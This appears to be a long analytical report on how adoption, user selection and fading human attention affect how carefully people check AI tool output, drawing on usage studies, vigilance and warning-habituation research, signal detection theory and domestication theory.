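ChatGPT's first users were mostly men. About 80% of its weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, as the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT*. By June 2025 more than half had typically female names, according to Quartz. Surveys of American adults show a similar change across all chatbots. The figures by sex come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026):

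| US adults who use chatbots | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% | 50% |
| Women | 28% | 47% |
| Ages 18–29 | 55% | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 41% | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 25% | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 12% | 23% |

Pew changed the wording of its question between the surveys, which may account for part of the rise. But the new wording would not easily explain why use grew by a fifth among the youngest adults while nearly doubling among the oldest.

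Men and women are now almost equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men use them daily, compared with 20% of women. Age makes a larger difference in usage. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of ChatGPT's messages in July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. Still, sampling messages will produce a younger and more practiced group than sampling people.

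The trend across countries depends on the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, and that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that use of Claude has become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rising from 45% in the previous report to 48%.

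Users' occupations remain far from representative of the workforce. In Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, about 30% of the Claude users surveyed worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Managers made up 23%, compared with 7%. Anthropic also dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it examined, so occasional users are missing. Other data suggest that lower-income households have been slower to adopt AI. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 77% of households earning at least $150,000 had recently used AI, compared with 40% of those earning under $25,000, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

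People who didn't choose their tool are especially hard to find in published usage data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) leaves out enterprise and education accounts, which employers and schools provide. The share of US employees who use AI at work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Some of these employees use personal accounts, but many of the others won't appear in data on individual plans.

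### A test with used cars

Cars offer a way to check whether later owners differ from first owners. Someone who buys a new car with driver assistance may have chosen that feature, while the next owner may have wanted a cheap car in good condition. Used cars make up about 70% of US passenger vehicle sales, but most research on driver assistance has studied people who bought new cars.

*Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,466 people for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. The researchers asked mainly about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance, and lane centering, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Buyers of new cars rated their own understanding of both systems higher than buyers of used cars did, but the researchers found no such difference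 when they tested that understanding. Both groups understood the systems only partly, used them at similar rates and held similar attitudes toward them.

From self-ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that second owners understood the systems less well than new-car buyers did. New-car buyers may have been more confident because sellers spent slightly more time explaining the systems to them and praised the systems more often. The explanations seem to have left out important information, since fewer than one in six buyers in either group said the seller had told them when the systems might not work as expected.

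The result is a good reason not to assume that later users know less, but it is a weak test of whether early and late adopters differ. Both groups had used the systems at similar rates before they bought their current car, so many of the second owners were not new to the technology. Mason and colleagues also recruited everyone through an online crowdsourcing platform, whose used-car buyers may be more at ease with technology than most. In an earlier survey by Reagan and colleagues, which Mason and colleagues review, buyers of new cars trusted the systems slightly more, and more of them could adequately describe two of the four systems covered. Neither survey included observations of driving, so second owners could still differ in how closely they watch the road.

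### When the mix of users changes the average

Even if newcomers behave exactly as earlier newcomers did, their numbers can change a tool's overall figures. Take rates like those in Anthropic's February study of Claude Code, and suppose that 20% of new users' sessions and 40% of experienced users' sessions run without approval. Then:

**overall share = (new users' share of sessions × 20%) + (experienced users' share × 40%)**

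The overall share is 24% if new users supply 80% of sessions and 36% if they supply 20%. Someone who saw only the overall share rise from 24% to 36% might conclude that people were becoming less careful, even though new and longer-term users each behaved as before.

Rapid growth can also hide changes in how individuals behave. Suppose the number of users doubles every six months, people count as new for their first six months, everyone runs the same number of sessions and nobody quits. Half of all users are then always new. If every user moves from 20% to 40% after the first six months, the overall share stays at 30% for as long as the doubling continues. Six months after sign-ups stop, it reaches 40%, which would look like a sudden change after years of steady figures. Claude Code's user base doubled within weeks early in 2026, so steady overall figures from that period are weak evidence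 of what individuals were doing.

An average can move in the opposite direction to the behavior of the people in it. Suppose the share is 20% among new users and 40% among experienced users. If new users supply 20% of sessions, the overall share is 36%. If a surge of sign-ups then raises new users to 80% of sessions, while the share among experienced users rises to 50%, the overall share falls to 26%, although no one has become more careful.

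An influx of beginners can make a tool's users look more or less careful, depending on the product. In the February data on Claude Code, beginners pulled the average toward manual approval. In its chat product, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with Claude and much less likely to simply hand it over. Between November 2025 and February 2026, users as a whole gave Claude slightly more autonomy. More casual users were signing up and some coding work was moving from the chat product to Claude Code, so the average may have risen without any individual delegating more.

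Comparing users by tenure avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of when people joined, because everyone with two years' tenure in February 2026 started in early 2024. Anthropic found that conversations by its longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country. Those adjustments can't remove differences in skill or patience that people had before they signed up.

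### People who quit

Long-standing users are also the ones who didn't give up. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Their absence can make it look as if the remaining users have learned with experience. If half of new users send two messages a day and half send six, the average is four. Once all the light users have left, the average rises to six, even though no one is sending more.

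OpenAI reports the same increase, with ChatGPT users sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. It left out accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days, but does not say whether people who quit later count as zero. If they do, those who stayed must have increased their use by more than 50%, but if they don't, some or all of the rise may come from light users leaving. OpenAI also found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months, but this count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

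Some researchers recruit only people who kept using AI. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 300 volunteers, each of whom needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This let the researchers follow the same people for long periods, and because the volunteers handed over existing histories, most had probably not been writing with a researcher in mind. But the entry requirements excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT for a month, found several errors and gave up.

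The direction of the bias in verification rates depends on why people leave. Suppose half of a group check 80% of answers and the other half check 20%, for an average of 50%. If half of the careful users quit because checking takes longer than doing the work themselves, the average among those who remain falls to 40%. If half of the careless users quit after a costly mistake, the average rises to 60% instead.

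People who stopped using a tool matter again if their employer later makes it compulsory. Suppose three-quarters of a pilot group kept using the tool and checked 40% of its answers. Nobody knows how much the other quarter would check if they had to use it, so the rate for the whole staff could be anywhere from 30%, if that quarter checked nothing, to 55%, if they checked everything.

### What to ask of a sample

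*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that results from people who know AI well may not transfer to less experienced users. The table gives the likely direction of this and other biases in predicting mature use from an early sample.

| Question | Likely direction of the bias |
|---|---|
| Did people choose the tool? | Overstates how well later users will know its limits; the effect on how often they check could go either way |
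| Could they judge the output themselves? | Overstates the catch rate if later users have less expertise |
| Did they know at the time that someone would look? | Usually overstates care |
| Did the researchers sample people or sessions? | Sampling sessions gives heavy users more weight; for Claude Code this probably overstates automatic approval among typical users |
| How fast was the user base growing? | Fast growth makes the average look more like beginners' behavior than it will later |
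| What happened to people who quit? | Overstates success and satisfaction if they are missing; the effect on checking depends on why they left |
| Are accounts from employers and schools included? | Leaving them out misses workplace rules and people who had no choice; the direction is unclear |

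## Whether attention fades with repeated use

Even if later users were exactly like the early ones, each might check a tool's output less as the tool became familiar. Psychologists have studied at least four ways this can happen. These work over different periods, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

| Mechanism | What brings it on | Period studied | What has helped |
|---|---|---|---|
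| Vigilance decrement: people detect fewer signals the longer they watch | Long, unbroken watching | Minutes to hours | Breaks, interruptions, feedback on performance |
| Complacency: people check automation too little | Reliable automation, with other work competing for attention | Single sessions, mostly | Removing the competing work |
| Habituation: people respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence | Repetition of the same signal | Minutes to three weeks | Time away (in part), changing how the signal looks |
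| Low-prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer | Rare targets | Single sessions, mostly | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback, higher rewards for finding rare ones |

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as their watch went on, though they were well trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a dial in steps, and observers had to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

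*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A decline that sets in within half an hour, and that a phone call can reverse, is unlikely to explain why someone checks less in their second year with a tool than in their first week. It could still matter if sessions get longer. A developer who used to watch a coding agent for five minutes at a time and now watches it for two hours may catch fewer errors, even if nothing else has changed.

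The decline isn't inevitable. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people practiced a detection task for several hundred trials until they could do it automatically, and their performance then stayed stable for the whole session. An experienced programmer who recognizes a destructive command at a glance may have a similar advantage.

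### Reliable automation and competing work

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) summarizes the classic experiment on complacency, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Non-pilots used a flight simulator with three tasks: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. When they monitored the engines by hand, they detected over 70% of the faults. When automation monitored the engines while they handled the other two tasks, they detected far fewer of the faults it missed. People whose only job was to supervise the automation did not show this drop.

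That last result suggests that the participants still had attention to give but were directing it to their other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reached the same conclusion from a larger set of studies. It found that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

This is a problem for any study in which participants only review AI output. Many people use AI tools so that they can do something else in the meantime. A paralegal who checks ten AI-drafted letters during an afternoon study might catch most of the errors, but far fewer at her desk, where she also has a phone to answer and a filing deadline. The difference could appear on her first day back, without any change over time. But if employers give users of a useful tool more to do, competing work will increase as use matures,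 and complacency may increase with it.

### Repeated prompts

Approval prompts and warnings are a special case because they look much the same each time. In an earlier online experiment, people clicked through a rapid series of dialog boxes, and only 14% noticed immediately when the content changed. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned the brains of 22 people while they viewed security warnings and ordinary software screens, each shown six times. Activity in visual areas fell with each repetition. The warnings produced more activity than the ordinary screens in some areas linked to arousal, but that response faded in much the same way for both.

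Experiments like these last about an hour, so they can't show whether attention recovers overnight. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments.

For the first, they scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same. The other half varied, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Both brain activity and eye movements showed habituation within each day and over the five days. People's eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

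Attention partly recovered between days. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer pauses each time they saw a warning again, or roughly 0.76 fewer by the fourth viewing. Overnight they regained about 0.37, about half of the day's loss. The eye-tracking data suggest that this recovery shrank over the week. The brain scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day, but a direct test of the scans did not detect a decline in recovery. People habituated more slowly to the varied warnings but did not recover more from them overnight.

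The second experiment measured whether people obeyed warnings, since they can look at a warning without obeying it. Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install three unfamiliar apps from it on their own phones, and rank them, each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as recording from the microphone at any time or charging purchases to their credit card. They believed that the store had no connection to the researchers and that they could lose their course credit if they approved too many dangerous apps.

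The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps, whether their warnings always looked the same or changed in appearance. After three weeks, those with unchanging warnings refused 55%, while those with changing warnings refused 76%. Students were also more likely to refuse after at least a day without warnings. This evidence is weaker, because the effect was significant on a one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided one.

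Several explanations other than habituation fit the results poorly. The students knew the rule, and at the end they still rated the risky permissions 6 out of 7 for concern. Risky requests made up more than a third of all warnings, so rarity can't explain the fall. But the students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule. Someone who has installed a dozen supposedly dangerous apps without harm has some reason to take the next warning less seriously. Both groups could have learned this, and only the appearance of the warnings differed. The 21-point gap after three weeks is therefore good evidence that repeating warnings that look the same reduces attention, while the 11-point fall among students who saw varied warnings could come from habituation, learning or boredom with the task.

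An earlier paper by the same team, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), followed people over a five-day workweek and concluded that single-session studies of habituation are valid proxies for longer ones. This is plausible for the pattern of decline, since attention fell both within a session and over the week, and varied warnings held attention better in both. The 2018 figures support it less well for the rate of decline. Within a day, pauses fell by about 0.25 with each repeat viewing, but over all 20 viewings in the week the average drop was about 0.10. Projecting the single-session rate over the week would have predicted more than twice the actual decline, because it would have ignored the partial recovery overnight.

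Anthropic's coding-agent testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. If habituation explains the decline, they had probably only partly recovered by the next day.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In a 2005 simulation of baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfamiliarity may have contributed to that gap, since players had seldom seen the rarest items.

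Reviewing AI output is more like the screening in this research than like Mackworth's task. His signals vanished after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays up until the expert moves on. An AI-drafted contract also stays in view until its reviewer moves on.

Signal detection theory explains how someone can miss more errors without getting worse at recognizing them. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell faulty cases from sound ones, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the person requires before objecting.

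Suppose that each AI output gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks, and that *x* is the strength of that impression. For sound outputs, *x* follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty outputs it follows the same curve centered on *d′*, which measures sensitivity. A given impression is then more likely to come from a faulty output than from a sound one by the factor

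**L(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2)**

The reviewer should also consider how common errors are. If a share *p* of outputs are faulty, the odds that this one is faulty are L(x) × p/(1 − p). If missing an error is exactly as bad as rejecting a sound output, the reviewer should object whenever those odds exceed 1, which means whenever

**L(x) > (1 − p)/p**

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a threshold for the impression itself. The reviewer should object when *x* is greater than

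**c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′**

The catch rate is the part of the faulty outputs' curve that lies above *c*. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, this gives

**catch rate = Φ(d′ − c) = Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p)/d′)**

For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, the results are:

- If half of outputs are faulty, (1 − p)/p is 1, the threshold *c* is 1, and the catch rate is Φ(1), or 84%.
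- If 10% are faulty, (1 − p)/p is 9, *c* is about 2.10, and the catch rate is Φ(−0.10), or 46%.
- If 1% are faulty, (1 − p)/p is 99, *c* is about 3.30, and the catch rate is Φ(−1.30), or 10%.

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases and makes the best possible use of what she sees. She objects less often when errors are rare because a slightly odd sentence is then weaker evidence of an error.

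Higher stakes push the threshold back down. If missing an error is *k* times as bad as rejecting a sound output, the reviewer should object whenever L(x) exceeds (1 − p)/(kp). The catch rates for the same reviewer become:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Equal stakes | A miss is 10 times as bad | A miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 46% | 85% | 99% |
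| 1% | 10% | 44% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 44% |

The ideal catch rate stays roughly level only if the stakes rise about as fast as errors become rarer. As a tool becomes more reliable, each remaining error can therefore become less likely to be caught. The chance falls further if the remaining errors are also subtler. When errors appear in 1% of outputs and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, a fall in *d′* from 2 to 1.5 cuts the ideal catch rate from 10% to 1%.

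The same arithmetic complicates experiments with planted errors. Suppose 1% of a tool's outputs contain errors and researchers plant enough more to raise that share to 10%. An ideal reviewer who notices the change will catch 46% of errors during the test, then go back to catching 10%.

### When less checking is the right response

As in Lijo's model of checking time, a lower catch rate here doesn't mean that more harm gets through. Per 1,000 outputs, the ideal reviewer with equal stakes misses 54 errors when 10% of outputs are faulty and 9 when 1% are. The number of missed errors still falls, though only sixfold for a tenfold drop in faulty outputs.

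She would also gain little by staying as suspicious as before. If she keeps the threshold that suited the 10% error rate after the tool improves, she will catch three or four more errors in every 1,000 outputs but reject about 17 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably true of drug doses but probably not of meeting notes.

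Some of the decline that psychologists measure may be a correction of this kind. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who detect fewer signals over a session have often raised their criterion for reporting one without losing sensitivity, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 published studies, described in *The vigilance decrement*, supports this explanation. Participants at first reported more signals than there were, then adjusted until their reports matched the true rate. If new users of AI tools also overestimate how many errors they will encounter, their early catch rate is high partly because of that mistake, and it will fall as they learn the true error rate.

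The defense works only if reviewers roughly know the stakes and the error rate, and users rarely know the error rate. The person checking is also often not the one harmed by a miss. A clerk who sends a sound benefits decision back for review loses ten minutes, while an applicant whom the tool wrongly refuses may lose a month's rent. The clerk may therefore check enough for her own interests but far too little for the applicant's. Incentives can change this to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

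### Do real reviewers behave like the ideal one?

The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted their criterion strongly toward answering "absent," by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change. The theory predicts this pattern. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

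Caruso and colleagues also found a much larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Many real jobs provide no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect. AI tools differ in how much feedback their users get. A developer who approves a change and then sees the program run has her approval confirmed, and after hundreds of approvals she may become very unlikely to suspect a problem. A manager who reads AI summaries of meetings she didn't attend may never find out which ones were wrong.

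Without feedback, rarity can have the reverse effect. In some experiments, people sorting items one at a time began to count more borderline cases as members of a category once clear members became rare. By analogy, an editor whose AI tool no longer invents quotations might start to count its questionable commas as errors. In search tasks, however, Caruso and colleagues note that withholding feedback has weakened or removed the usual shift but has not reliably reversed it.

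Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The criterion shifts less when people get no feedback on accuracy, and Dewis and colleagues gave none, so their result may be compatible with the meta-analysis. They also relied on people's own reports of their thoughts.

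Whether missed errors are excusable depends partly on whether the reviewer has raised her criterion for flagging errors or stopped paying attention. A reviewer who has sensibly raised her criterion lets doubtful cases go but still stops the blatant ones, while an inattentive reviewer may miss both. The two can look alike in the data because inattentive reviewers also raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer errors.

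Blatant planted errors help separate fading attention from a sensible response to rarity. If a dangerous command is obvious enough that *d′* is 4, an ideal reviewer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad should catch 80% of such commands, even when only 1% of requests are dangerous. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6%. A sensible response to rarity is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, unless the testers hardly cared about misses in a test environment.

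Remedies for missed rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

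### The first failure after a long run of success

Averages over many errors can hide what happens the first time a trusted tool fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied that first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had a decision aid that gave correct advice for several trials, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice without warning. A control group never had an aid.

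While the aid was right, people who had it were faster and more accurate than the control group and had a lower workload. When the aid disappeared, they slowed down and became somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) extends the idea to automation in general, arguing that the more a system helps when it is right, the more it hurts when it fails. For users of AI tools, the experiment suggests that a confident wrong answer is more dangerous than a refusal or an outage. Wickens and colleagues recommend that decision aids show when their confidence is low.

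A short pilot may end before most participants have encountered a serious error. Suppose a tool makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses and each employee uses it ten times a day. After eight working weeks, or 400 uses each, about two-thirds of employees will not have encountered one. The pilot's results will mostly describe people for whom the tool has always worked, and will contain little information about how people cope when it fails.

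Experiencing failures probably makes people more watchful. In several studies cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how common signals were in the later test. Similarly, people stayed readier to report a target after the bursts of frequent targets had ended. Telling people to be careful seems to help much less. Mackworth's exhortations failed, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

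If these effects last, when people started using AI may affect how carefully they check it. Someone who started with an early chatbot that regularly invented sources was in effect trained with frequent signals, and may be more watchful than a new colleague whose first AI tool is nearly always right, even when both use the same product. A study of early users would then overstate how carefully later users will check, however long it followed them. But the training experiments tested people soon after they trained, and one bad experience with a chatbot in 2023 may have no effect by now.

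### From weeks in a study to years of use

None of these experiments followed people for even one year, so any claim about mature use is an extrapolation. Extrapolation is safest for effects that already appear in people with long experience. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers in how far rarity shifted their criterion. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. Years of experience evidently don't eliminate the problem, although these findings don't show whether it grows. Targets in laboratory studies are also seldom as rare as real ones. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, whereas three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease.

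Incident records come from real work over long periods, but they are selective. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's database of aviation incidents in which 77% of the cases of suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. This shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often, because pilots who were paying attention and caught the fault would mostly not appear among those cases.

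The app-store experiment lasted three weeks, which is too short to show whether refusals would keep falling or level off. In the model that Vance and colleagues fitted, each warning a student saw in the unchanging format reduced the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7%. If that continued for another three weeks, students would refuse only about 15% of risky apps. In the eye-tracking experiment, however, more than half of the week's fall in attention came between the first day and the second. If refusals followed a similar pattern, the students might still have been refusing about half of the risky apps months later.

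## How a tool becomes routine

The experiments on attention lasted three weeks at most, which is too short for a tool to become routine in a household or an office. Media researchers and sociologists have studied how people gradually come to use a new device without much thought. They rarely counted errors, but their theories help explain how a habit of checking starts and what can end it.

### Domestication

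*Domestication* is the process by which people fit a new technology into their routines, spaces and values, much as they would tame a wild animal. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley set out the theory in a 1992 chapter, *Information and communication technologies and the moral economy of the household*. A household buys goods on the open market, but its members decide what to do with them according to their own values and history. They call this the household's *moral economy*. One family bans the television at dinner while another eats in front of it. Two households could likewise check the same AI assistant's answers in very different ways.

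The theory divides domestication into four processes, which Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, defines roughly as follows:

- **Appropriation:** managing the technology's entry into the home.
- **Objectification:** giving it a place there, both physically and symbolically.
- **Incorporation:** fitting it into routines and schedules.
- **Conversion:** showing it to other people, and so telling them something about oneself.

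A hypothetical family shows how checking might change as a tool becomes routine, though Silverstone and colleagues were not writing about checking. The son is allergic to peanuts, and his parents are considering an AI assistant that plans dinners and orders the groceries.

During appropriation, the parents argue about whether to use the assistant. The father wants his evenings back, but the mother worries about the allergy. They agree to try it if she compares every recipe with the allergist's list of foods to avoid. Researchers who visited in the first month would find her checking every recipe, because that was their condition for using the assistant.

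Objectification begins when the family puts the assistant on a tablet next to the stove. The allergist's list hangs on the fridge until the family needs the space for the school calendar and puts the list in a drawer. Checking the list now takes a little more effort, though nobody has decided to do it less often.

With incorporation, meal planning becomes a Sunday evening routine, and the father takes it over because he is free then. If the couple always read the ingredients aloud before ordering, he will probably keep doing so long after both have stopped worrying. But the checking may end when he takes over if the mother did it only when she felt uneasy.

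Conversion comes when the parents recommend the assistant to another family with an allergic child and mention that it hasn't made a mistake all year. They may look less carefully for mistakes after vouching for it. Their friends hear that the tool is reliable, but not about the argument that led to the checking. But the friends may ask how to make sure about the peanuts, and the mother may get the list out of the drawer.

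These processes overlap, and people can go through them again. Haddon and Silverstone later studied how changes in circumstances altered the way teleworkers, single parents and people around retirement age related to their technologies. When the son starts cooking for himself, the family will have to work out again who checks.

The theory also applies to work. Haddon describes research on "professional domestication" in a collection that Berker and colleagues edited in the mid-2000s, which looked at how new technologies fit, or fail to fit, into existing work arrangements. An office has its own moral economy, including views on which mistakes are embarrassing and whose time is worth saving.

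Designers can make a technology easier to domesticate. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, retell the history of the radio. A receiver from 1924 displayed its wires and valves, but manufacturers later hid them in wooden cabinets that suited the living room. Listeners lost little by this change. An AI product that hides its sources behind a clean, confident answer may also fit in more easily, but its users need those sources to check the answer.

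### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Some tools become infrastructure, meaning that other activities depend on them. Star and Ruhleder's influential *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996) argues that a system is infrastructure only in relation to what someone is doing. The water supply is infrastructure to a person cooking dinner, but to a city planner it is a problem to work on. Three of the features the paper lists matter most for checking.

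Infrastructure is *embedded*, meaning it sits inside other structures. Suppose an insurer's claims software starts using AI to fill in the cause of damage. The clerk sees a completed box like all the others and has no particular reason to doubt it, so a mistake can pass into the payment and the customer's next premium. She also can't easily opt out, because the AI is part of the claims software, which she needs to do her job.

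People *learn infrastructure as part of membership* in a group. A trainee reporter finds that everyone in the newsroom transcribes interviews with the same AI tool, and she learns it from the person at the next desk. Domestication researchers call helpers like this colleague "warm experts" (Haddon, 2011, *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*). If her colleagues replay the recording before they print a quotation, she will probably learn to do that too, so joining a group can preserve the habit of checking as well as erode it. A trainee who insists on typing her own transcripts may look slow or difficult to her colleagues.

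Infrastructure also *becomes visible when it breaks down*, but many AI errors don't interrupt anything. A newsroom notices when its transcription tool goes offline, but if the tool turns "fifteen" into "fifty," it keeps running and the article goes to print. People who start checking only after a visible failure may therefore let errors through for years. They also find out only during an outage whether they can still manage without the tool, and by then it may have been a long time since anyone typed up an interview by hand.

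Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, software meant to help geneticists who work on a tiny worm share their data. Its builders consulted users extensively and users liked the system, but many had trouble signing on and using it, and many turned to the new World Wide Web instead. Anyone relying on users' early satisfaction would have wrongly expected the system to become part of routine laboratory work.

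People can also get used to a tool without understanding it well. For *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) interviewed 20 women who used the companion chatbot Replika daily, almost half for at least three years. The women talked to it while shopping or doing chores and described it as simply a machine, but some also thought it had feelings. According to Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life*, a summary of the study, many had a limited understanding of how AI works, including beliefs about hidden control. The researchers recruited keen users from online communities, so these beliefs may be less common among other users. Still, the interviews show that people can use a system daily for years without learning how it works, so it is risky to assume that long-standing users know where it is likely to go wrong.

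### What students typed over a year

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used domestication theory to study a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates at one American university, a total of 10,536 messages. Two researchers coded a sample by hand, and an AI model then labeled the full set using their categories.

Most of the use was quick and practical. The phrase "Group of answer choices," which comes with a pasted multiple-choice question, appeared in 1,391 messages, while "are you sure" appeared in six. The researchers found trust calibration, their term for questioning or testing an answer's reliability, among only 7 of the 36 students.

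How students checked answers depended on the task. They could test code by running it, but for conceptual questions they relied on lecture notes, textbooks or whether an answer sounded right. They often accepted the structure of an answer but rejected its details. In one ten-turn exchange about a chemical engineering problem, a student supplied the correct equation after noticing that ChatGPT had left out the density.

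Ammari and colleagues use the term *repair literacy* for the skill of diagnosing AI failures and recovering from them. Students corrected particular mistakes, rejected whole answers or rephrased their questions. Not all of this was verification. One student wrote "i said its A, so say that," which would have worked equally well whether or not A was right.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), an earlier paper on the same logs, reported that students often persisted after a breakdown instead of giving up. But some conversations just stopped. When a student asked for recent young-adult fiction, ChatGPT invented a novel and gave a detailed synopsis. The student asked where to find the book, then asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as students quietly adjusting how much they trust ChatGPT. That is possible, but this student may instead have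 believed the book was real and left to look for it.

These chat logs leave out any checking done outside the chat, so more than 7 of the 36 students may have verified answers, and the logs only weakly support the researchers' statement that students more often accepted fluent answers without verification. The published counts combine the whole year, so they can't show whether anyone checked less in spring than in autumn.

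The version of ChatGPT matters too. The messages all date from July 2024 or earlier, since the researchers labeled them that month. ChatGPT used the phrase "as an AI" in 132 messages and mentioned its September 2021 knowledge cutoff in 63. Ammari and colleagues list such disclosures among the things that prompted students to doubt an answer. If newer versions disclose their limits less often, students will have fewer reminders to check.

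The 2025 paper also found that students who used ChatGPT for coding, multiple-choice questions or job applications were more likely to keep using it. Mistakes in code often show up when the program runs, but an applicant may never notice a mistake in a job application. The share of mistakes that people catch in mature use will therefore depend partly on which tasks become habits.

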